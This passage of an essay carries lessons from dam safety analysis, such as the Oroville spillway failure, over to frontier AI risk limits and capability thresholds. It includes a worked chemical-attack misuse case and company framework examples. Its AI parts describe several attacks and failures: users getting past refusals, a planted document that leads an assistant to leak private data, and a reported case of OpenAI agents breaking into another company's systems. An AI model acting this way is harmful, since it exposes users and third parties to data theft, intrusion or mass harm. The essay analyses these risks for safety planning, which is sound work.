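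The team also believed that the rock would not erode. Geologists had described deep areas of weathered rock before the dam was built, but the department's staff later came to think of the hillside as solid rock under a few feet of soil. When they estimated in 2009 how much material the emergency spillway might wash away, they assumed a loose layer 3 to 4 feet thick, although a table in the same study listed weathered material as deep as 36.5 feet.

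Nobody on the review teams specialised in spillways, and the investigators found no record that anyone had ever examined the chute's design, construction and performance together in detail. In 1969 inspectors called the large flows from the drains under the chute "mystifying", but later inspectors came to regard these flows, and the cracks above the drains, as normal. More frequent inspections would probably not have helped, because people already knew about the symptoms and had stopped worrying about them. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Potential Failure Mode Analysis* (2019), a chapter of the manual it shares with the Corps, warns that a team can identify failure modes adequately only after reading all the relevant background records.

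The incident changed what agencies look for. FERC's *After Action Panel Report* (2018) re-examined the inspections and review sessions of 2004 to 2014 and recommended improvements to both. FERC's *Engineering Guidelines for the Evaluation of Hydropower Projects* (2021) define failure to include partial or operational failures that have major consequences but do not release the reservoir.

The Bureau of Reclamation now studies failures that don't breach the dam, which it calls "incomplete failure modes". To keep the list manageable, it considers only events that are visible and unusual enough to cause public concern or disruption, serious economic or environmental damage, or harm to its own ability to operate. Teams place each one on a four-by-four grid of yearly likelihood and economic cost. These failures tend to be more likely than breaches because fewer things have to go wrong. Reclamation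 has set no numerical limit for them, and it accepts that it will sometimes be more sensible to pay for the damage if one happens.

### Do chains of events miss too much?

Some engineers think the problem goes beyond a narrow definition of failure. A year before Oroville, Hartford, Baecher and colleagues (2016), in *Operational Safety of Dams and Reservoirs*, proposed analysing a dam as a whole system, including the gates, the operators and the flow of water through it. Hartford, in *Functional Modes and Failure Modes* (2021), argues that a team working with chains of events has to foresee every condition that could strain the dam and every way events could unfold from there. Even a fairly simple system has a great many such chains, so the team will miss some and its analysis will make the dam look safer than it is. Hartford thinks the method other industries use, which starts from how each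 component can fail, also overstates safety, but much less than analysing chains of events does.

A dissertation that Baecher supervised, *A Systems Reliability Approach to Flow Control in Dam Safety Risk Analysis*, describes these methods as least suitable for systems that rely heavily on computers, involve complicated interactions between people and machines, or divide decisions among several organisations. A related dissertation, *A Systems Reliability Approach to Modeling Operational Risks in Complex Engineered Systems*, instead models how a dam's parts depend on one another and change over time, and how human error and outside disturbances affect them.

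Oroville supports this criticism only partly. The 2014 team could describe both spillway failures well enough as chains of events. It dismissed them because it was wrong about the rock and because it was looking for a different kind of disaster. But the evacuation came from an interaction between the two spillways, the power plant and the managers' decisions, and a team that studied each spillway separately could easily have missed that interaction.

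The Independent Forensic Team thought that describing complex failures as a linear chain tends to oversimplify them, but that the method was probably adequate for most dams. France and colleagues, who reviewed the federal agencies after Oroville, were more favourable. They found the risk programmes "appropriate and sound" and thought risk analysis had improved how Reclamation and the Corps set priorities. They also wanted the agencies to account for human error, ageing equipment, faulty controls and failure modes that depend on one another. Baecher was a member of this panel, so at least one prominent critic wanted to keep the existing method and extend it. The Corps has also been open to extending it. Its risk adviser Robert Patev co-wrote the 2016 book, and Patev, Komey and Baecher (2017), in *Operational Safety at U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Dam and Hydropower Facilities*, call estimating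 operational risks a critical piece of the Corps' work.

### Ranking the risks of an AI developer

An AI developer also has a portfolio, made up of deployments. The same model might answer questions in a free chatbot, write code inside a customer's network and help the developer's own researchers. Each type of access has different failure modes, so it makes sense to rate each combination of model and access type separately.

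In an invented example, a developer has set a limit of 0.01 expected deaths a year for each product and is considering one failure mode in each of three products.

| Failure mode | Yearly probability | Deaths | Expected annual deaths | Plausible range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent disables a hospital's records, and patients get the wrong treatment | 1 in 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 | High |
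| A chatbot user gets around the refusals, grows a dangerous virus with the model's help and releases it | 1 in 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.0002 to 20 | Low |
| A pharmacy assistant suggests a fatal dose, and the pharmacist misses it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.002 | High |

Ranking by expected deaths alone would put the virus first, but Reclamation's approach would give a different order. The whole range for the hospital agent is above the limit, perhaps because the developer has records of similar but less serious accidents. The developer should therefore fix the agent now. The range for the virus runs from far below the limit to far above it, so the developer would first study the risk, for example by measuring how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory and how often people try to get around its refusals. The pharmacy assistant needs only routine monitoring, though a cheap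 fix such as an automatic dose cap might still be worth making.

Copying the five ratings exactly would be a mistake, though. A high estimate with low confidence usually puts a dam in the fourth group, where routine monitoring may be enough for now. That is easier to defend for a dam that has stood for 80 years than for a model released last month. In the example, even a 1 in 100 chance that the top of the range is right contributes 0.2 expected deaths a year on its own, 20 times the limit. A developer would do better to borrow the Corps' rule that nothing gets the lowest rating until someone has evaluated it fully.

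The developer can also limit the danger while it studies the problem. Restricting access is the closest equivalent to lowering a reservoir, because it gives up some benefits immediately and can work before anyone fully understands the fault. For example, the developer might give detailed answers about viruses only to biologists whose identity it has checked. Cheaper measures include having people review more of the suspicious conversations, or rehearsing the model's withdrawal and keeping an older one ready to replace it. "Do no harm" also applies here, since switching off the hospital agent without warning could disrupt the care it was meant to support. The developer can't restrict access to copies of the model that people have already downloaded, so it would have to consider this before allowing downloads.

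A no-increase rule would be demanding for a company that keeps launching products. Ten new products could each stay under the limit and still raise the company's total risk considerably, so the developer would have to add up the risk across all of them. It could offset the risk of a new product by retiring an older model or strengthening a safeguard elsewhere. As at Reclamation, the starting level of risk would also have to be acceptable, which makes the rule stricter than a test of marginal risk alone. Adding up the risk is also harder than for most dams, because one trick for getting around refusals may work on every model the company sells, so several products could fail together. France and colleagues wanted dam agencies to handle this kind of dependence better.

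The systems critique probably matters more for AI than for dams, because the critics describe systems like an AI agent in a hospital, which runs on computers, works with people and leaves decisions to more than one organisation. The developer should also log incidents in which nobody dies. If the agent disables the records for an hour and the staff manage on paper, the developer still learns something about the first half of a fatal failure mode.

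The biggest practical difference between dams and AI systems is how quickly they change. A dam stands for decades, and the Corps normally inspects each of its dams at least every five years and fully reassesses the more hazardous ones at least every ten. An AI developer may add a new model or a new way of using one within weeks, so it would need a quick ranking at every major release. It could perhaps use a method like FERC's, in which a team places failure modes in broad categories of likelihood and harm, based mostly on existing information. FERC warns that such a ranking is usually enough to decide what to study next, but not to show that a risk is tolerable.

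Speed also changes which repairs are the best value. A new spillway can protect people for decades, but a fix for one model may be useless once its successor arrives. A developer with a limited safety budget might therefore do better to improve what all its models share, such as monitoring and checks on who gets access.

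## The view that safeguards should be derived from a stated risk limit

The developer in the previous example had set a limit of 0.01 expected deaths a year for each product. Several groups of researchers want real AI developers to start with a stated limit too, and then work out which safeguards would keep each system's risk below it. They usually call the limit a risk threshold or a risk tolerance.

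### The case for starting with a limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it says how much. It might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. When they wrote, three leading companies had published capability thresholds, but none seemed to have a clear limit on risk. A developer can use a capability threshold to recognize when a model has become dangerously good at biology, but the harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society can defend itself. A company that considers only whether a capability could cause a disaster, and not how likely that is, may set its thresholds too strictly.

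A risk limit applies to the harm itself and can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for very different dangers. Without a common unit, a company could tolerate a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Koessler and colleagues admit that a company could avoid this by estimating its risks consistently, without setting a limit. But a limit also commits the company in advance, which matters because once a model is finished and the launch date is close, the company has strong reasons to find almost any estimate acceptable.

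A limit also lets the developer choose the safeguards. A rule that requires a particular kind of filter may soon be out of date, but under a limit the developer can replace the filter with anything that works as well, and has an incentive to find something cheaper.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, worry that if a company has no stated limit, each model can be a little more dangerous than the last, with slightly less adequate safeguards, without the company ever breaking its own rules. They also argue that every developer's choice of safeguards already implies a limit, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

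The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and it shapes their advice. They also discuss three objections that better estimates would not fully answer:

- General-purpose AI, like electricity, has more uses than its maker can foresee or answer for. They reply that regulators can restrict the limit to certain harms, such as single events that cause large-scale damage and for which no other company could be held to account.
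- A company that must show a number below a limit has a reason to produce a low number. Regulators could check the estimates, or companies could ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no assessor controls the total.
- A limit requires judgments about the value of a life, of future generations and of the environment, on which people disagree. But companies already make these judgments whenever they release a model, only without saying so.

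The last reply is partly convincing, because a company that refuses to state a risk limit still exposes people to some level of risk. But this doesn't show that a stated limit would be better than the level of risk people already face.

Developers have adopted little of this approach so far. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that the criteria in use are mostly capability thresholds, which stand in for likelihood and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework a score of 10% on stating its risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities. That framework defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but sets no limit on its probability.

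### Should the limit decide, or only inform?

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because tests of what a model can do are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. If an analysis suggests that a company's biology threshold allows more risk than its limit, the company has a reason to tighten the threshold. It could also leave the threshold alone if the capability has substantial benefits or if there is good reason to distrust the estimate.

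They also think the limit could be used more directly, as a check in case the capability thresholds are badly placed or out of date. A company that exceeded it could have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or run further tests. They would give limits a larger role in decisions if risk estimates become more reliable.

Koessler and colleagues recommend limits partly to guard against motivated reasoning, but this advice lets a company set aside an estimate it distrusts, so the company can still use motivated reasoning to justify exceeding the limit. The guard works better if someone outside the company has to agree to the exception.

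Campos and colleagues take the stricter view that a developer must pause development if it cannot make its safeguards as strong as the limit requires, and resume only when it can. But they acknowledge that linking measured capabilities to risk is still difficult with current methods, so their rule depends on research that has not yet succeeded.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford, proposes different methods for different dangers. It recommends numerical estimates where the evidence is good enough. Cyberattacks are its best candidate, because companies already record incidents and minor attacks will probably come before major ones. Where the margin of error is too wide, a developer would use a set of representative scenarios, or capabilities if even scenarios are impossible. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial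 Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends using several criteria together when no single measure is reliable. It argues for limits that are "good, not perfect" and that err on the side of safety.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found broad support for this kind of mixture among 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds were suitable, and its wording may have suggested that they are desirable.

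### What a limit has to specify

The simplest limit is a probability of a given amount of harm in a given time, for example a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage. Campos and colleagues prefer this form. For harms whose size is hard to measure, they would accept a limit on the probability of a described scenario, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A limit can also be a line on a chart, like the one for dams, with a different probability for each number of deaths. Several limits can also divide risks into tiers, each with its own required response. The British system described earlier has two limits, and the ALARP duty applies between them.

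Whoever sets a risk limit, whatever its form, must state which scenarios it covers, because a limit that covers fewer scenarios has to be stricter to keep total risk the same. American regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which hardly changed the overall level. A separate limit of 100 in a million for each danger would have allowed three times as much risk.

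The limit must also specify a period and a place. The American nuclear regulator considers people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk. An AI limit may have to cover the whole world, since people can use the model from almost anywhere and attack targets anywhere. A 12-month period would suit company planning, but building a biological weapon can take several years, so a limit that counts only attacks in the same year as the model's help would miss these cases.

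Setting a limit also requires deciding what counts as harm caused by AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover direct effects, such as an attack by someone who used the model, and exclude indirect ones, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to it. Where AI worsens an existing danger, they would usually limit the increase in risk rather than the total. The increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

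### Which number?

The proposals give few numbers for AI, and those are illustrations. Raman and colleagues use placeholders in theirs, such as a rise of "x%" in the reach of misinformation. The table compares these illustrations with real limits from aviation and nuclear power.

| Field | Event | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
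| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year | Behrens and Özcan |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor each year | Behrens and Özcan |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Koessler and colleagues |
| AI (illustration) | An event that kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10 million a year | Buhl and colleagues |
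| AI (illustration) | $500 million in economic damage | 1 in 100 a year | Campos and colleagues |
| AI (illustration) | Damage to critical infrastructure that a language model made possible | 1 in 10 a year | Campos and colleagues |

The aviation figure looks by far the strictest partly because it is for a single hour. Campos and colleagues calculate that it amounts to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Per year, this is almost nine times looser than the American limit on large releases from a reactor. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour or a reactor, so a limit could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. Caputo and colleagues stress that society is exposed to the risk from all companies together. If 20 companies each met the limit of 1 in 10 million a year, the combined chance would be about 1 in 500,000 a year.

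Copying another industry's risk limit would not settle what the limit for AI should be either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from one another, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits. Shipping regulators, an exception, used aviation to estimate how much economic benefit should outweigh one death, then applied that ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would be a poor measure for AI because it may leave out benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

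Legislators have so far set only part of a risk limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This sets a severity threshold, but "plausibly" does not specify a yearly probability.

### Extending the dam line

The Bureau of Reclamation's line for dams shows how much the shape of a limit matters. Its sloping segment limits expected deaths to 0.001 a year, and its flat segment, above 1,000 deaths, limits the annual probability to 1 in a million. Reclamation did not draw the line for disasters that could kill millions, but either segment could be extended to cover them.

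| Deaths in one event | Flat segment: yearly probability | Flat segment: expected deaths a year | Slope: yearly probability | Slope: expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |

For an event that kills a million people, the sloping version is 1,000 times stricter than the flat one. A developer that needed safeguards to reduce its risk tenfold under the flat version would need to reduce it 10,000-fold under the sloping one, with the same model and evidence.

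Both versions have problems. Reclamation's practical reasons for the flat segment, such as dams competing for one repair budget, do not justify accepting 8,000 expected deaths a year from a new product. The slope treats each expected death equally, but nobody could show from experience that an AI disaster has only a 1 in a billion chance of happening this year. A regulator that applied the slope literally and put the burden of proof on the developer would probably prohibit any system that could plausibly kill a million people. Some people would welcome such a ban, but they could argue for it without deriving it from a risk limit.

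### From the limit to the safeguards

Once there is a limit, the derivation has six steps:

1. State the total risk that the developer may impose.
2. Give each scenario a share of the total.
3. Estimate the risk from each scenario without safeguards.
4. Divide that risk by the scenario's share, to find how many times smaller it has to become.
5. Divide this reduction among particular safeguards.
6. Estimate the residual risk with the safeguards in place, and compare it with the share.

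Campos and colleagues describe the total risk limit as a budget. A company that wants its model to excel at coding might allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other dangers, with expert advice on whether the benefits justify doing so.

The company cannot repeat the whole analysis every day, so it translates the result into a measurable sign of danger, such as the model's score on a test, and a measurable sign of protection, such as how often people get around its refusals. Campos and colleagues call these key risk indicators and key control indicators, and pair them in if-then rules. In their fictional example, a model that solves 60% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, needs a specified level of security against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

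Fixing any two of the risk limit, the model's capability and the protection determines the third. In theory, a developer can fix the limit and the capability, then build the protection they require. But Campos and colleagues think that few strong safeguards exist against the worst harms, so in practice the developer has to take the available protection as given and restrict the model's capabilities instead.

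Developers would do most of the work on safeguards before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and a company under pressure to meet a release date may be tempted to compromise. During training, they would mainly measure capabilities and look for dangers that the earlier analysis had missed.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The third step, estimating the risk without safeguards, is the hardest. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, and the dam engineers' chains of events are one version of it. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to a 1975 American study of reactor safety, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and follows the possible outcomes, while a fault tree works backwards from a disaster to its causes.

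*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI developers cannot simply copy this. To assess a power network, an engineer can list the generators, lines and circuit breakers, find out how often each fails and combine the rates. A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can change with every update, and it may cause harm in ways its designers never listed.

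Their version therefore starts with what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. The team imagines each of these in turn at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. It might ask, for example, what harm becomes possible if a model plans much better but has no new access to tools. The team also looks for pairs that are dangerous together. It considers both harm from failure, such as a model giving wrong medical advice, and harm from success, such as a model competently helping a criminal. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harm from success to be greater, though it is harder to test for.

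The team then traces each route to harm in both directions. In one example, an assistant can save outside documents for later use. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question and forwards private data to the attacker. The team traces this route forwards from the assistant's ability to take in documents and backwards from the leak to what would have made it possible. Finally, the team places the likelihood and severity of each route in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

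Broad bands reflect the uncertainty and are good enough when a risk is hundreds of times above the limit. They are less useful close to the limit, where an error of one band can turn a pass into a fail.

Jackson and colleagues compare two other methods. In the first, by Murray and colleagues, analysts estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They start from historical data, ask experts how each figure should change given a model's test scores, and use simulation to calculate how uncertainty in the estimates affects the result. The second method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. This makes it easier to represent safeguards that tend to fail together. However, the number of probabilities to estimate can grow exponentially as the network becomes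 more complex, and a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

All these methods cover only the scenarios someone chose to include, so Jackson and colleagues warn that the estimated total risk may be only a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a risk limit, but not that it meets one. For the same reason, a risk model may be good enough for choosing between two safeguards but not for approving a release.

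### A worked misuse case

A hypothetical company sells access to a chatbot that can answer a wide range of chemistry questions. The company limits total risk to 0.005 expected deaths a year. It allocates 0.002 to cyberattacks, 0.001 to poison gas attacks and 0.001 to all the other scenarios it has identified, and keeps 0.001 in reserve for those it has not. A successful gas attack would kill 10 people on average, so the limit for this scenario is 0.0001 successful attacks a year.

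Experts estimate that 20 groups a year would try to use the chatbot for such an attack. Without safeguards, half of them would get useful help, and the help would add 0.008 to a group's chance of success. The number of additional successful attacks a year is:

20 × 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.08

This is about one attack every 12 or 13 years. It is 800 times the limit, so the safeguards have to reduce it at least 800-fold.

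The company plans three safeguards. Identity checks miss 20% of the groups, the chatbot's refusals fail against 5%, and staff who monitor conversations miss 10%. The company can multiply these rates if the safeguards are independent, meaning that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next. But groups that get past the refusals have probably learned to disguise their requests, and the disguise may also fool the staff. Suppose these groups evade the monitoring half the time.

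| Successful attacks a year | Independent safeguards | Monitoring misses half of those who pass the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| After identity checks | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| After refusals | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| After monitoring | 0.00008 | 0.0004 |
| Limit | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The monitoring could still miss only 10% of a general sample of bad requests, so a company that tested each safeguard separately might never discover the problem. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models treat their figures as independent, rarely with any justification. Checking this takes a lot of work, because a model with 5 figures has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 figures has 45. The assumption is even less likely to hold when attackers learn from their failures.

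All three safeguards also depend on the company running the chatbot on its own computers. If someone stole the model and published it, the risk could return to 0.08 a year. A 1% yearly chance of this would add about 0.0008 to the expected number of attacks, eight times the limit, however good the refusals and monitoring were. Even if the safeguards were independent, the company would need to keep the yearly chance of theft below about 1 in 4,000 to stay within the limit.

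Raman and colleagues therefore think that some limits should be applied without counting safeguards that users can remove or get around. They are especially concerned about models that anyone can download. Under such a rule, the chatbot's risk would be 0.08, and none of the three safeguards could make it acceptable.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose each group already had a 0.002 chance of success without the chatbot. The 20 groups would then carry out 0.04 successful attacks a year. No safeguard on the chatbot could bring the total below this, so it makes sense here to limit only the increase the chatbot causes.

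But suppose a rival's chatbot already adds 0.007 to a group's chance. Compared with that, the new chatbot adds only 0.001, so the risk without safeguards falls from 0.08 to 0.01, and the identity checks and refusals alone are enough to reach the limit. The next company could then use this chatbot as its baseline. Raman and colleagues warn that total risk could grow exponentially in this way while each release looked harmless. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with an internet search and no AI, would avoid this.

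The estimates are also uncertain. If the evidence is consistent with an added chance of success as high as 0.02, the residual risk could be 0.0002 even with independent safeguards, which exceeds the limit even though the best estimate meets it. Raman and colleagues say a developer could compare either estimate with the limit, but should test more if the range overlaps it. Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer that is larger where measurements are worse and where the potential harm is greater. If the company copied Reclamation's target for repairs, a tenth of the limit, it would need an 8,000-fold reduction instead of an 800-fold one.

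### When the system fails the test

If the monitoring really does miss half of those who pass the refusals, the company has to reduce the risk by another factor of four or find some other way to proceed. It could:

- improve the monitoring until it misses at most one in eight of the people who get past the refusals;
- add a fourth safeguard that stops at least three quarters of those who evade the other three, preferably one that works differently, such as a check on who buys the necessary chemicals;
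- remove enough chemistry from the training data that the chatbot adds 0.002 to a group's chance of success instead of 0.008;
- give gas attacks a larger share of the total limit;
- collect better evidence about the doubtful estimates before release;
- withhold the chatbot, or the parts of it that give detailed help with chemistry.

Giving gas attacks a larger share of the risk limit is the easiest option on paper, but they would then take up 0.004 of the 0.005 expected deaths, leaving 0.001 for cyberattacks, every other known scenario and the reserve. More evidence could raise the estimate as easily as lower it, but it is still worth having if the company waits for the results.

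The company might also ask for an exception because the chatbot is useful to chemists. Caputo and colleagues think that benefits should eventually count in such decisions, but that nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare them with the risks. Granting an exception after a failed test would also weaken the commitment the limit was supposed to provide.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to choose among the safeguards. In one, the company works from a menu that lists each safeguard's cost and estimated effect. It picks safeguards until the risk is low enough, and an auditor checks the result. This is cheap and encourages companies to invent better safeguards. But it lets a company aim just below the limit, which Reclamation forbids its dam designers to do. If the company in the example trusted the independent estimate of 0.00008, it would see no reason to buy more safeguards,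 though the true figure might be five times higher.

In the other approach, a regulator requires certain safeguards for each tier of risk, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this might be better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. The two approaches can be combined. Caputo and colleagues suggest that protection against theft, for example, may be worth requiring regardless of cost. In the chatbot's case, a theft would undo all three of the other safeguards.

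## The view that safeguards should follow from measured capabilities

The company in the gas attack example had to guess how many groups would try to use its chatbot and how much it would help them. AI developers mostly avoid such guesses when they decide which safeguards a model needs. They test what the model can do and, if it reaches a capability threshold, add the safeguards they assigned to that threshold.

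### Why developers start with capabilities

A developer can find out within days whether a model can break into a well-protected web browser, but it has no way to observe the yearly probability that the model will cause a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, although they prefer risk limits in principle.

With a threshold, engineers also know what to build before they need it, and a company can act before it is certain that a model has crossed the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections against weapons-related misuse as a precaution, because the model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer rule out that risk.

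A capability threshold is a clear trigger for safeguards only while developers have tests that models can still fail. As models improve, it gets harder to show that they haven't reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to say with confidence that its models had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

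### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds.

| A model reaches the threshold if it could: | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current filters, access controls and security at least as strong as now | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
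| Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Apply similar protections to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded attackers, with much stronger security against theft |
| Carry out sabotage, for example inside an AI company, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
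| Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, and research unusually strong security | A strong argument that neither states, insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

None of these thresholds has a numerical limit on residual risk, and Anthropic does not define how large an increase would be "significant". Instead, every three to six months it publishes a risk report, in which it assesses the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

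Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now commits only to its own plans, in the middle column, and treats the right-hand column as a goal for the industry. It makes two exceptions for models that reach the last threshold. If Anthropic had a clear lead, it would delay development until it could make the strong argument. If all its competitors could already make such an argument, it would delay development until it matched their protections.

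OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the residual risk. The company's top management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

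Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before general release. A governance body then decides whether the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. The framework doesn't give a number for that level either.

In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses any risks. AI developers decide in advance which capabilities matter, but largely wait to decide how much risk is acceptable until they have a particular model to release.

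### The EU Code's tiers and safety margins

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to do more of this in advance. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For each of the main large-scale risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the company always has a next trigger.

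The company must then explain and justify how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed some abilities, the model may improve after the assessment, or users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and better prompting has raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 percentage points. A cautious company would treat the tier as reached at 45%. If the risk is unacceptable once the margin is included, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

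The Code lets each company set the tiers and the size of the margin, so two signatories could accept very different levels of risk. The legal and voluntary systems also coexist. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal requirements such as the AI Act, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

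On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model could reach that threshold. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help, or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not rated any of its earlier models above High.

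The company had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks.

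By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. While working on that test, the model discovered two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

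OpenAI announced its decision to release in the same statement. It judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, although at first only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August.

Astra shows what a threshold can do. OpenAI accepted delays and costs before it was sure that the model was dangerous, and it did not need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But the trigger came late. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, yet Astra already had the abilities when OpenAI noticed them, and much of the company's research was still running without the necessary protections. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

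The release decision is harder to check. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of what it was. But someone who gets through to Astra also gets a more capable model. If that made severe harm ten times as likely, for example, the risk after refusals would be about twice as high as before. OpenAI has other protections, such as filters outside the model, which might more than compensate. Its announcement has no estimate of their combined effect, so outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI got from the test results to its conclusion.

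### Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons

Anthropic treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as having reached its lower biological threshold, so it applies protections to them, including filters that block dangerous biology requests.

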